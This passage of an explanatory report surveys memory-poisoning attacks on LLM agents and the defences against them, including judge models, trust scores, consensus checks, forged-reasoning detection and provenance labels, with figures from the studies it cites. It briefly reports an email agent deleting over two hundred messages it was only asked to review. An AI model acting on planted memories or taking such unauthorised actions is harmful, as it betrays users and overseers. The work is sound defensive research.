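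The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that there are none, because victims may not notice the attack. The Bedrock chatbot's user would have seen a normal booking, and someone whose assistant favours one supplier may think the supplier is good. A user who did suspect something would have to connect the answer with a page they opened weeks earlier. Microsoft acknowledges that this delay makes the attacks harder to investigate.

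### How OWASP and MITRE classify the problem

Two organisations whose lists security teams use to plan their work have given memory poisoning its own entry. One is OWASP, a software-security non-profit, which released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* in December 2025 with "Memory & Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by one of the entry's leaders, describes the defining feature as persistence, meaning that hostile content enters the agent's memory or context and the system continues to trust it when it plans and acts later. Using the Claude Code case as its example, the post argues that settings files deserve the same scrutiny as memory, since both shape what the agent does next.

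MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The ATLAS entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) covers attacks that persistently change an agent's behaviour by manipulating its context. Its two branches are "Memory", in which the attacker gets a model to add instructions or preferences to its memory, and "Thread", in which the attacker relies on earlier messages in the same conversation. The entry is therefore broader than memory poisoning, which has to carry over to another session.

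insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a copy of the entry, lists its purpose as persistence and its maturity as "Demonstrated", which means in research or controlled environments. ATLAS also has a label for techniques that have gone further. The July release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), marks poisoned agent tools as "Realized" and cites a malicious email tool that somebody had published for real users. The lower label for context poisoning fits the product demonstrations, but it sits oddly with Microsoft's findings, which Microsoft itself files under AML.T0080. Perhaps attempts without a measured effect don't count as realised attacks.

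### Where the poisoned examples are

In these product cases, attackers planted instructions in ChatGPT and the Bedrock chatbot, false facts in Gemini, and false project rules in Claude Code, while the marketing campaigns planted preferences. None of them used a set of worked examples. MITRE's definition of the memory branch likewise mentions instructions and preferences. Evidence that few-shot poisoning works comes almost entirely from the laboratory, and no public case shows an outsider using it against a deployed agent.

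That suggests few-shot poisoning is rarer in practice than planted instructions, which may be because planting an instruction is easier. If an assistant will save "remember this company as a trusted source", an attacker doesn't need to invent a dozen cases that imply the same thing. Most of these products also store facts, notes and summaries, whereas few-shot poisoning works best on an agent that retrieves past cases as examples. As companies adopt agents that learn from their own work, more deployed agents will have the kind of memory the attack requires.

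The evidence is also biased towards attacks that are easy to recognise. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", but twelve false expense approvals would contain none of these. To find them, someone would have to compare the agent's records with the claims employees filed.

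## Defences that judge what a memory says

Many defences against memory poisoning are more elaborate versions of the word search that Microsoft recommends. They check the text of a memory to determine whether the agent should keep or use it. A system can run this check when it writes the memory, when it retrieves it, or both.

How long a defence spends checking memories depends on when it checks them. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector that checks each new memory in about 2 milliseconds and keeps any it rejects out of the store. A check at retrieval has to run again for every request, and takes longer the more memories the agent retrieves. But it can judge a memory against the task at hand, and it can catch poison stored before the defence was in place.

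### Keyword filters and judge models

A keyword filter rejects memories that contain suspicious phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It uses almost no compute, but it misses the same orders when they are worded differently. The obvious improvement is to ask a language model whether the memory looks malicious.

Judge models are also sensitive to wording. Torres and colleagues tested two existing prompt-injection detectors on the emails from GhostWriter, their attack on office assistants. One, a model trained to detect injections, caught none of them. The other, a general-purpose GPT model prompted to look for injections, caught 85% of the emails written as orders but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests. The GPT model seems to have been detecting an authoritative tone.

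A judge can also raise false alarms. Dong and colleagues gave their agents a general prompt for spotting malicious records. It wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless cases on one hospital database but only 3 of 50 on another, so a developer who tested it only on the second would have missed the problem. The prompt also missed many malicious records, catching 53 of 135 on the shopping agent and 29 of 90 on the multiple-choice agent.

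### Trust scores that fade with time

A system can also give each memory a score instead of a yes or no. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues score every candidate memory from 0 to 1. A guard model assesses whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question and whether the answer is right, and further checks look for known signs of poisoning. The agent stores only memories that score high enough. Each memory's score then falls as it ages, and the agent stops using the memory when the score drops below a threshold.

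Decay is meant to clear out old poison, but it lowers the scores of true memories just as fast. Suppose scores halve every 90 days and the threshold is 0.5. A note that receipts are compulsory, stored 120 days ago with a score of 0.9, is now at 0.36, so the expense agent ignores it. A false approval stored last week at 0.7 is still above the threshold, at 0.66. Dong and colleagues similarly object that an attacker who uses the agent like any other user can plant a memory shortly before the victim's request, so it has no time to fade.

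Sunil and colleagues tested the defence with 101 poisoned queries to a hospital-records agent, and it was too strict with one model and too lenient with the other. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate memories reached the scoring stage. None scored above 0.4, so the agent rejected them all, which was safe but left its memory empty and therefore useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agent accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

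A better threshold would not have fixed the Gemini version of the guard. Every memory it accepted, poisoned or good, had a score of exactly 1.0, and every one it rejected had 0.4 or less, so any threshold between those values gives the same result. The scoring could also check answers against the dataset's correct ones, which a deployed agent would not have.

The more encouraging result in the paper involves no defence at all. Sunil and colleagues ran MINJA, the attack that works through ordinary queries, on an agent with an empty memory and on one that already held six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient:

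| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six legitimate memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53% | 0% |

The two models seem to have been protected in different ways. For GPT-4o-mini, the legitimate memories mostly displaced the poison from the search results, which included it in 27% of cases, down from 100%. Llama still received the poison almost every time, but followed the correct examples beside it. The experiment covered only one pair of patients and one question, and PipePoison later succeeded against stores with a thousand harmless memories. A company therefore shouldn't rely on its legitimate records for protection, though they do help against an attacker who hasn't prepared for them.

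### Deciding what to save

Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry to counter GhostWriter. It combines a policy on what to save with a screen on what the agent retrieves. They tried three policies of increasing strictness.

The loosest defence asks a judge model whether the information will be useful later. It barely helped, as the agents still stored about 80% of the poisoned emails with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini and nearly all with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Usefulness is a poor test of safety because a false rule about receipts looks very useful to an agent that handles expenses.

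The middle policy has the judge score four things from 0 to 1: how identifiable the origin is (o), how reliable the information seems (r), how much the memory resembles an instruction (t), and how useful it is (u). Ordinary code then calculates

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and saves the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability below 0.6. An instruction in a stranger's email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, which gives a vulnerability of 0.8, so the agent rejects it. The same instruction from the user has o = 1 and a vulnerability of 0. With this policy, agents running on Gemini still stored 70% to 84% of the poisoned emails, and DeepSeek hardly improved. The emails in this test described false facts or made polite requests, and the formula is hardest on open instructions.

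The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects a memory if the judge thinks it could redirect messages, leak information or permit unauthorised actions. Otherwise it combines the remaining scores, such as those for the memory's source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify its claim. A second judge then looks for signs that the memory manipulated the first judge. The policy cut the share of poisoned emails stored to an average of 15% on GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. On Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the format, the share was 77%.

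The retrieval screen is another judge, which drops memories that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With both the strictest policy and the screen, the attack changed the agent's behaviour in under 12% of cases on average for the three better models and 20% for Llama. Without any defence, it did so in at most about 60% of cases.

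The defence reduced the agents' performance only modestly. Torres and colleagues measured how closely the agents' answers matched reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For A-MEM, one of the five memory systems, the score fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on the models that lost accuracy, and the agents chose the right tool about as often as before. These are the best figures for any saving policy discussed here. However, the tests covered 16 attack scenarios and one simulated working week, and the attackers did not know the defence existed.

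### Comparing a memory with its neighbours

All these checks judge each memory mostly on its own. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, argue against this because a poisoned memory may look reasonable until the agent applies it to a particular task. Their defence compares the memories that an agent retrieves together.

The expense agent might retrieve four memories for a new field-travel hotel claim. A-MemGuard first has a model reason from each memory separately, then reduces each piece of reasoning to a short chain of entities and relations. Three of the chains might be "hotel claim, requires, receipt", and the fourth "field travel, exempt from, receipt".

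Next, a judge model reads all four chains and writes a consensus plan, here that the agent should ask for a receipt. It compares each chain with this plan and marks it consistent or inconsistent. In the paper's general notation, the agent keeps the memories

M_val = {mᵢ : S(ρᵢ, P) ≤ τ}

where ρᵢ is the chain from memory mᵢ, P is the set of all the chains, S measures how far a chain departs from the rest, and τ is the permitted distance. The judge's yes-or-no decision takes the place of S and τ in the main version. The agent drops the fourth memory and plans with the other three.

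To keep a bad decision from becoming a precedent, A-MemGuard saves the rejected chain in a separate store of lessons, which records reasoning to avoid. Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard turns its plan into a chain and searches the lessons for similar ones. If it finds any, the agent has to reconsider its plan in light of them. If another memory later led the agent to exempt field travel, it would see its earlier mistake before paying.

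Wei and colleagues tested this against AgentPoison, in which the attacker writes to the store directly, and against MINJA. On the hospital agent, attack success at retrieval, an early stage of the attack, fell from 100% to about 2% or less, which is the basis for the paper's headline reduction of over 95%. The share of attacks that worked from start to finish fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. MINJA's success on multiple-choice questions fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini. These are large improvements, and a judge that inspected memories one at a time did far worse in most of the same tests.

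With the defence, accuracy on harmless hospital questions fell from 83.0% to 71.3% in one set-up and hardly changed in two others. Accuracy on general knowledge questions usually rose. The defence also roughly doubled the text the model had to process, from about 3,600 tokens to 7,800.

Removing the lesson store raised the attack's success rate only from 36% to 41%, but accuracy fell from 64% to 38%, so the lessons seem to help the agent's ordinary performance more than its security. When the agent compared eight retrieved memories instead of two, the attack's success rate fell from 42% to 4% and accuracy rose from 47% to 66%.

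Wei and colleagues also tried detecting outlying chains with numerical thresholds, which take less computation than a judge. One method, which looks for chains that don't belong to any cluster, cut the attack's success rate to 19% at its strictest setting, but accuracy was only 42%. At a looser setting, accuracy and the attack's success rate were both 66%.

Comparison works only while most of the retrieved memories are sound. If three of the four memories about field-travel hotels are false approvals, the consensus will be that no receipt is needed. A-MemGuard would then drop the one accurate memory and could store its reasoning as a mistake to avoid. The assumption that poison is rare holds for the store as a whole, but the defence compares only the memories the agent retrieves, and MemoryGraft's few planted records made up almost half of those.

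Later tests by other groups were less favourable. *MAFIA* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard flagged 72% to 81% of the poisoned records an agent retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. Torres and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit memories made of plain facts, which give it no lines of reasoning to compare.

### Detecting forged reasoning

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents FARMA, an attack that exploits the weakness of consensus. FARMA forges entries in the agent's record of its own reasoning so that a safety check appears to have been done already, then adds more entries that support the forged ones. It succeeded in all 50 trials against a hospital agent, and still did so with either a keyword filter or A-MemGuard in place.

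Their defence, SENTINEL, checks memories in five layers. The first four are simple: a keyword filter, a label for the declared source, a limit on how untrusted that source may be, and a second search for suspicious patterns. The fifth, the Reasoning Guard, looks for five signs of forgery:

- an outside source for something that claims to be the agent's own reasoning;
- a claim to more past cases than the store contains;
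- an unusual density of phrases typical of forged records;
- an implausibly perfect history;
- a format that matches known forgeries.

Each sign contributes up to 0.2 to a total, and SENTINEL rejects the memory if the total exceeds 0.5. The count of past cases is the most interesting sign, because it checks the memory against the rest of the store. If the expense agent has approved 60 such claims according to a note but only eight according to the records, something is wrong, even if the note sounds innocent.

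| Agent | FARMA, no defence | With A-MemGuard | With SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

All these results are for GPT-4o-mini, and the hospital results were the same on two other models. The check uses fixed rules and no second model, so it added under a millisecond to each write. It rejected none of 326 genuine reasoning records.

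These figures overstate how well SENTINEL would do against a different attack. Karamchandani and colleagues derived its list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's own templates, so they were testing it on phrases it was built to detect. When they tried a reworded attack by someone who knew the rules, the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection. SENTINEL's other four layers made no difference to FARMA. Removing any one of them left the attack's success rate at 0%, while removing the Reasoning Guard returned it to 100%.

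### One test for several defences

Most of these defences did well against the attack their authors chose, which makes them hard to compare. Pan and colleagues ran several on their MemForm benchmark. These are the attack success rates on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as shares of the questions it got right without poisoning:

| Defence | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
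| None | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Keyword filter | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Sanitisation | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
| Judge model | 30.7% | 65.3% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 57.5% |
| Task Shield | 30.3% | 60.7% | 63.8% | 63.6% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 31.7% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 50.6% |

Sanitisation removes suspicious sentences and keeps the rest of the memory. Task Shield checks whether the instructions in a memory and the agent's reply serve the user's task. The keyword filter rejected no records, clean or poisoned, in the main tests.

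A-MemGuard's average comes mostly from its success against the order attack. Its consensus check evaluates all the records together, regardless of the order they arrived in, so it probably restores some of the evidence that later records had overwritten. It did little or nothing against the other four attacks. It could not check the content attack because that attack involves a single memory with no neighbours.

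On Claude Sonnet 5, no defence lowered the 35.2% average by more than 3 percentage points. A-MemGuard again reduced the rate for the order attack, from 37.1% to 14.2%, but the rate for attacks with forged evidence rose from 19.1% to 30.7%. Even with clean memories, A-MemGuard led the model to answer 5.2% of the eligible questions wrongly.

The cause is easiest to see in the scope attack, where every record is true. A judge reading "Approved a field-travel hotel claim with no receipt attached" finds no command, lie or odd source. The team leader's receipt would correct the rule, but the text the judge reads doesn't mention it.

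Pan and colleagues' counts of the records each defence flagged support this explanation. In poisoned scope cases, the judge model flagged only 3.7% of the records and A-MemGuard flagged 17.9%, but A-MemGuard flagged 46.5% of the records in the clean versions. A clean history contains exceptions and awkward cases, so its records disagree with one another, while records chosen to teach one broad rule agree. Disagreement is therefore a misleading sign of poison in these cases, and a defence that removes records that disagree may remove the exceptions that keep a rule narrow.

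Summaries of outside text cause a similar problem. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that when an agent summarises a hostile document, the result is a genuine summary by the agent's own model. Its content looks just like a harmless summary, so a defence would need a record of its provenance to tell them apart.

The test somewhat disadvantaged the defences, because Pan and colleagues had to adapt A-MemGuard and Task Shield to a different kind of memory and ran every model-based defence on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. A stronger model might catch more of the forged records, but it would still find nothing false in a true record.

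### Rare poison and false alarms

When poisoned memories are rare, even a good classifier can flag far more clean memories than poisoned ones. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 memories are poisoned. A classifier that catches 95% of the poisoned memories and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones would catch 95 poisoned memories and flag 1,998 clean ones, or about 21 false alarms for every poisoned memory caught.

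In general, if p is the share of memories that are poisoned, d the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of clean memories that it wrongly flags,

false alarms per catch = f(1 − p) / (d × p)

| Share poisoned | Poison caught | Clean memories flagged | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 2% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 21 |
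| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 76% | 45% | 590 |

The first three rows use the same classifier. It would look almost perfect in a laboratory test where half the memories are poisoned, but in a real office it would exhaust anyone who had to review its alarms. The developer has to reduce the false alarms, because catching more poison hardly helps: even a perfect catch rate leaves 20 false alarms for each poisoned memory caught.

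The last row uses figures from the middle of the ranges that *MAFIA* reports for A-MemGuard. Those ranges count a record each time the agent retrieves it, so the 590 is only a rough estimate for a store with this little poison.

SENTINEL raised no false alarms on 326 clean records, which is a good result, but the test is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate that would matter in practice. If the true rate were 0.9%, a test of this size would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. At that rate, and with 1 memory in 1,000 poisoned, SENTINEL would raise about nine false alarms for every attack it caught, even if it caught them all. Developers also can't assume that a measured rate will stay the same after they change the model. Deshmukh and Das say in *MemShield* that no existing defence guarantees a limit on false alarms that still holds after such a change.

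The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with a flagged memory. If it only asks the user to confirm the memory, 21 extra questions over a year may be tolerable. If it deletes every memory it flags, the expense agent in this example loses 2% of its good memories, and unusual but legitimate cases are probably most at risk.

### What cheap filters still stop

A filter can be useful without stopping every attack. Karamchandani and colleagues keep a keyword filter as SENTINEL's outermost layer, even though it does nothing against FARMA, because it rejects naive attacks with negligible computation before the more demanding checks run. Many real attempts are naive, including the marketing prompts that Microsoft found, and a short list of phrases could catch a good share of them.

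A filter may also weaken the attacks that get past it, because an attacker who can no longer plant a blunt command has to plant a fact or a record of a past case. In Dash and colleagues' tests, HERMES acted on stored commands far more often than on false facts or records. Similarly, in GhostWriter, emails that tried to make the agent exceed its permissions worked much less often when they described or requested the change than when they ordered it. For the other goals in GhostWriter, descriptions and requests often worked about as well as orders, so the benefit of a filter depends on the attacker's goal.

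## Defences that restrict what a memory may do

Content filters fail when a poisoned memory looks ordinary. Another group of defences limits what a memory can do, usually according to where it came from, without trying to detect whether it is poisoned. The expense agent could safely keep "field travel: no receipt needed" in its notes, provided the payment system never paid a claim because of that note.

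### Separate stores

The simplest restriction is to give each user a separate memory. MINJA works only if one user's agent retrieves what another user planted, so separate memories block it. They also stop conventions from spreading accidentally between colleagues. They would help the expense company less, because an employee who plants false approvals probably wants their own claims paid.

A developer can also separate memories by task, but this would prevent only a small part of the harm, because the poison in *MemoryDojo* mostly affected the kind of task it was written for.

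Strict separation can stop attacks but also prevent an agent from completing most ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested IsolateGPT, a defence that runs each application in its own container, on AgentDojo. This benchmark consists of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 6.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence. *MemLineage* simulated a memory sandbox that withheld all stored memories. The sandbox stopped all three attacks but also made all four harmless tasks fail.

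### Keeping raw text away from the main agent

AgentSys, Wen and colleagues' own system, keeps the agent that makes decisions separate from the text it needs information from. Before the main agent opens a hotel's email, it must list the fields it needs, such as the hotel's name, the number of nights and the total. A temporary worker agent reads the email, fills in the fields and is then discarded. If the email also claims that finance has dropped the receipt rule, the worker has no field in which to report that claim.

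Before the worker uses a tool that changes something, a validator model compares the action with the user's request. The validator never receives the email. If it rejects the action, another model strips instruction-like text from the email and the worker tries again.

With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo's security cases from 30.7% to 0.8%, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks (64.4%) than without the defence. Isolation without the validator or the stripping cut attack success to 2.2%, but task completion fell to 56.1%.

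Hostile text can still get through the barrier, because a text field can hold a whole sentence and the main agent checks only that the result is valid structured data, not that it matches the fields requested. A false total in the "total" field also passes. AgentSys protects the context window during one task, and Wen and colleagues did not test stored memory. An agent that wrote its memories only from the main agent's context should store less hostile text, but this is an inference.

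### Rules the agent cannot rewrite

In February 2026 an email agent deleted more than two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review. The owner had told it to confirm before acting, but that instruction disappeared when the agent compacted its context. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) use the case to argue that memory is part of an agent's permission system, even if nobody designed it that way.

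Such rules can be kept in a store that the agent can read but not change, but they also need to be enforced outside the agent, because an agent can dismiss a rule it has read. At the expense company, the payment system itself would have to check for a receipt or a recorded exemption.

Cerruti and colleagues' experiments suggest that correcting a memory store can prevent most of the unauthorised actions its errors cause. Over a series of sessions with no attacker, models kept records of who could approve what in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When the records wrongly showed an action as permitted, a second agent carried it out in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced those records with the correct permissions, the agent carried out the action in 1 of 390 trials.

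That store was ideal because the researchers already knew the right answer. They also tried a more realistic one, in which a model extracted each change in permissions, a separate system added it to a log that could not be edited, and ordinary code worked out the current permissions from the log. The agent then carried out 9.3% of the requests it should have refused, down from 23.4%. But it also carried out fewer legitimate requests, 68.6% instead of 93.0%, because the model often failed to extract a change. A company whose managers entered policy changes themselves would avoid that problem.

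Letting the agent make the entries is risky. When Cerruti and colleagues fed the agent's own action log back into its memory, the models created 171 permission records based only on lines from that log. A control group that received neutral updates created four.

### Labels that travel with the data

Fixed rules cover only what someone has written down, but an agent also needs outside facts, such as a hotel's price. Information-flow control lets the agent use such facts under restrictions. The system labels each piece of data with its source, carries the label through every later operation, and checks it before any important action.

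CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known defence of this kind for language-model agents. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes two models. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model extracts values from outside text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it.

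When asked to pay a field-travel claim, the planner might write a program that gets the total from the hotel's email, looks up the employee's bank account in the payroll system, checks for a receipt and pays. The email can influence the total, but it can't add a step or remove the receipt check. If the company's policy requires bank accounts to come from payroll, the interpreter also blocks a payment to an account number taken from the email.

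Reports differ on how much this reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Wen and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini, found that no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell from 63.5% to 30.0%. A weak model probably struggles to write the program, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at coding. Better coding may not help with tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds. *PerMIT* cites a benchmark of such tasks on which CaMeL completed none.

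### Carrying the labels into memory

CaMeL's tags belong to the values in one program, but a memory has to keep its label after the task ends and through every rewrite. For the expense agent, this would work as follows:

| Step | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A hotel's email arrives | Finance has exempted field travel from receipts. | Untrusted: hotel email |
| The agent extracts a memory | Field travel is exempt from receipts. | Untrusted: hotel email |
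| The agent merges it with a user's note | Field travel: claim by Friday, no receipt needed. | Untrusted: hotel email, user |

If an employee asks about receipts, the agent may mention the memory and its source. If a claim arrives without a receipt, the memory can't authorise payment, so the system refuses the claim or asks a person.

Ordinary memory systems lose information about where a claim came from. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven styles of memory writing on seven models, using histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that couldn't authorise its later use. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unauthorised claims became memories that looked authorised. The remaining combination avoided this only by storing none of them. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes the same loss when coding agents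 compact their context, and notes that OWASP advises developers to attach provenance to every memory write.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that summarising must never give a memory more authority than its source had. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the label of untrusted text to any notes the agent derives from it, and to the output of a trusted tool that repeats it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that sending poison through a trusted tool restored attack success to 100% if the system trusted whatever that tool returned. Success fell to zero if the poison kept its original label, though the study did not build the label tracking.

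*PerMIT* hides untrusted memories from the main agent, which sees only a reference to each one. A separate model that has no tools searches the memories. To use a value, the agent has to send it to a gate, where a person or another model sees the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved for that tool at the gate.

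They tested this on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attack planted in one session takes effect in another. The table compares an undefended searchable memory with *PerMIT*, with the agent's own model deciding at the gate. The usefulness score is a harmonic mean over seven abilities, so it falls to zero if the agent loses any one of them:

| Model | Attack success: undefended | *PerMIT* | Usefulness: undefended | *PerMIT* |
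|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 82 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 0% | 67 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 0% | 54 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | 99 | 79 |

*PerMIT* also searches memory differently, which may explain why usefulness rose for three models. The experiment was a weak test of the gate's decisions, because even a gate that approved everything let through at most 10% of attacks.

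The proof assumes that the source labels are right, that nobody can alter stored entries and that the gate displays values accurately. It covers who authorised a value but not whether the value is correct. Approving a value for a tool also allows more than a user might expect, because the approval isn't limited to one task, purpose or date. If a manager approves a hotel's bank account for one refund, the agent can later use that account in an unrelated payment without asking again.

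### When a summary mixes its sources

The merged note in the expense example contains a real deadline from the user and a false exemption from the hotel, so the whole note is now untrusted. Any notes the agent merges with it become untrusted too. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that labels can disappear when a model paraphrases, but that distrusting everything derived from outside text could prevent much of the agent's useful work.

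*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) includes an extremely cautious policy. A session becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads outside content or retrieves an untrusted memory. From then on, the session can't use tools that send data out, and everything it writes to memory is permanently untrusted. This provably works, because any session that retrieves a planted memory becomes untrusted and so can't send data out. But the expense agent reads other people's documents all day, so nearly all its sessions and memories would soon be untrusted.

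In *PerMIT*'s comparison, this policy lowered GPT-5.4's average score across the seven abilities from 99 to 67 with searchable memory, and eliminated at least one ability on every model. Attacks still succeeded in 10% of cases with GLM-5 on two other types of memory. The proof should rule out these successes, so the implementation or the way successes were counted probably differed from what the proof covers.

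Zhan and colleagues found a similar drawback when they gave each memory the label of the least trusted item in the conversation it came from. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1% of cases, but so did authorised ones, which agents completed in 53.9% of cases with accurate labels.

*MemLineage* tries to label a memory only according to the sources that influenced it. A model or an algorithm estimates the influence w of each source on the new memory, from 0 to 1. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new memory c takes the worst level among its influential sources:

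level(c) = max{level(p) : w(p, c) > τ}

Here p is a source and τ is the threshold for counting it as influential. Suppose τ is 0.3. If the hotel's email has an estimated influence of 0.5, the note is untrusted. If the estimate is 0.2, the email doesn't count as influential and the note is trusted. An attacker could therefore try to keep the email's estimated influence below τ while still getting its false rule into the note.

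Repeated rewriting can have the same effect. In one of *MemLineage*'s simulations, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite. By the fifth it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the label is lost. An agent that rewrote its notes every Friday would trust the hotel's rule in the fifth week. Labels are guaranteed to persist only if every link in the chain stays above the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes labels more likely to persist, but it also leaves more notes marked as untrusted.

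Checking each detail of an action separately, just before the agent acts, avoids some of the dilemma. *MemLineage* can specify which sources may supply each detail, so an untrusted note elsewhere in the context window doesn't block the action. For a refund, the company might accept the total from the hotel's invoice, the bank account only from payroll and a receipt exemption only from the policy store. If an untrusted source supplies a different account, the system can replace it with the one from payroll.

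In 13 constructed cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this approach blocked every value the attacker supplied and completed nine of the intended actions. A rule that rejected any mixed context completed none. These scripted cases show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would succeed in real use. *MemLineage* also ran six banking tasks from AgentDojo with a live model told to trust tool results. Attacks succeeded in all six without the defence and in none with it.

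### Showing a label or enforcing it

A developer could show the labels to the model and rely on it to be careful. Describing a claim's source in the text of the memory does little on its own. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, it reduced the rate of unauthorised actions from 50.3% to 40.5%, and adding an explicit authority label reduced it to 2.7%. When a model assigned the labels automatically in a full run from conversation to action, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to none in 350 cases, with no loss of legitimate ones. The attacks did not try to fool the labelling model.

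*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared labels the model could see with labels the surrounding software enforced. Six models acted as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, in which outside documents planted false account details, contacts and instructions. Under enforcement, the software never merged trusted memories with untrusted ones, and it asked the user before letting the model use an untrusted value in an action. The simulated user approved one bad value in ten.

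Attack success in the table is the share of 150 planted items per model that later caused a wrong action. The last three columns come from runs without an attacker and give the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user:

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels shown | Enforced | Completed alone: no defence | Labels shown | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
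| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were almost enough for four models but clearly not enough for Llama or Terra. A company can't rely on its model being careful, especially if the provider may update it.

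The identical 86% follows from the design of the test. The agent needed 15 legitimate facts from outside documents, and each required one exchange with the user before it became trusted. Those 15 exchanges make up 14% of the 105 requests, which leaves the other 86%. If the same 15 facts served 1,000 requests, the share with exchanges would fall to 1.5%. An expense agent would benefit less, because employees keep staying at new hotels and each one would require another exchange.

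With the careful models, showing labels without enforcing them involved the user more often. After the user confirmed a supplier's account, the agent merged the answer with the old untrusted note, which made the answer untrusted too, so the agent asked again. For Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges concerned something the user had already supplied. Keeping memories of different trust levels separate therefore protects the user and saves them work.

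These attacks used fixed wording and did not adapt to the defence. Enforcement doesn't depend on an attack's wording, but it does depend on the user rejecting bad values. When the simulated user approved half of them, attack success on Llama rose to 15.3%. Motwani's simulated user also always knew the right answer, whereas a real user might look it up in the same poisoned email.

### False rules from trusted users

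A source label can be assigned without judging a memory's content, but *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that a trusted memory may therefore be wrong. If a manager waives receipts for one trip, the agent may store "field travel: no receipt needed". The label correctly identifies the manager as the source, so every defence based on origin will accept this overly broad rule.

In one case studied by Cerruti and colleagues, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrows the permission to lunches. A catalogue entry later lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the agent's memory then records the wider category. The researchers tested a filter that kept only permission records whose cited sources all had the authority to grant them. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly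 because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that authority. With the filter, memory still permitted 5.4% of the requests that should have been refused, because some records from authorised people had the wrong scope or had expired.

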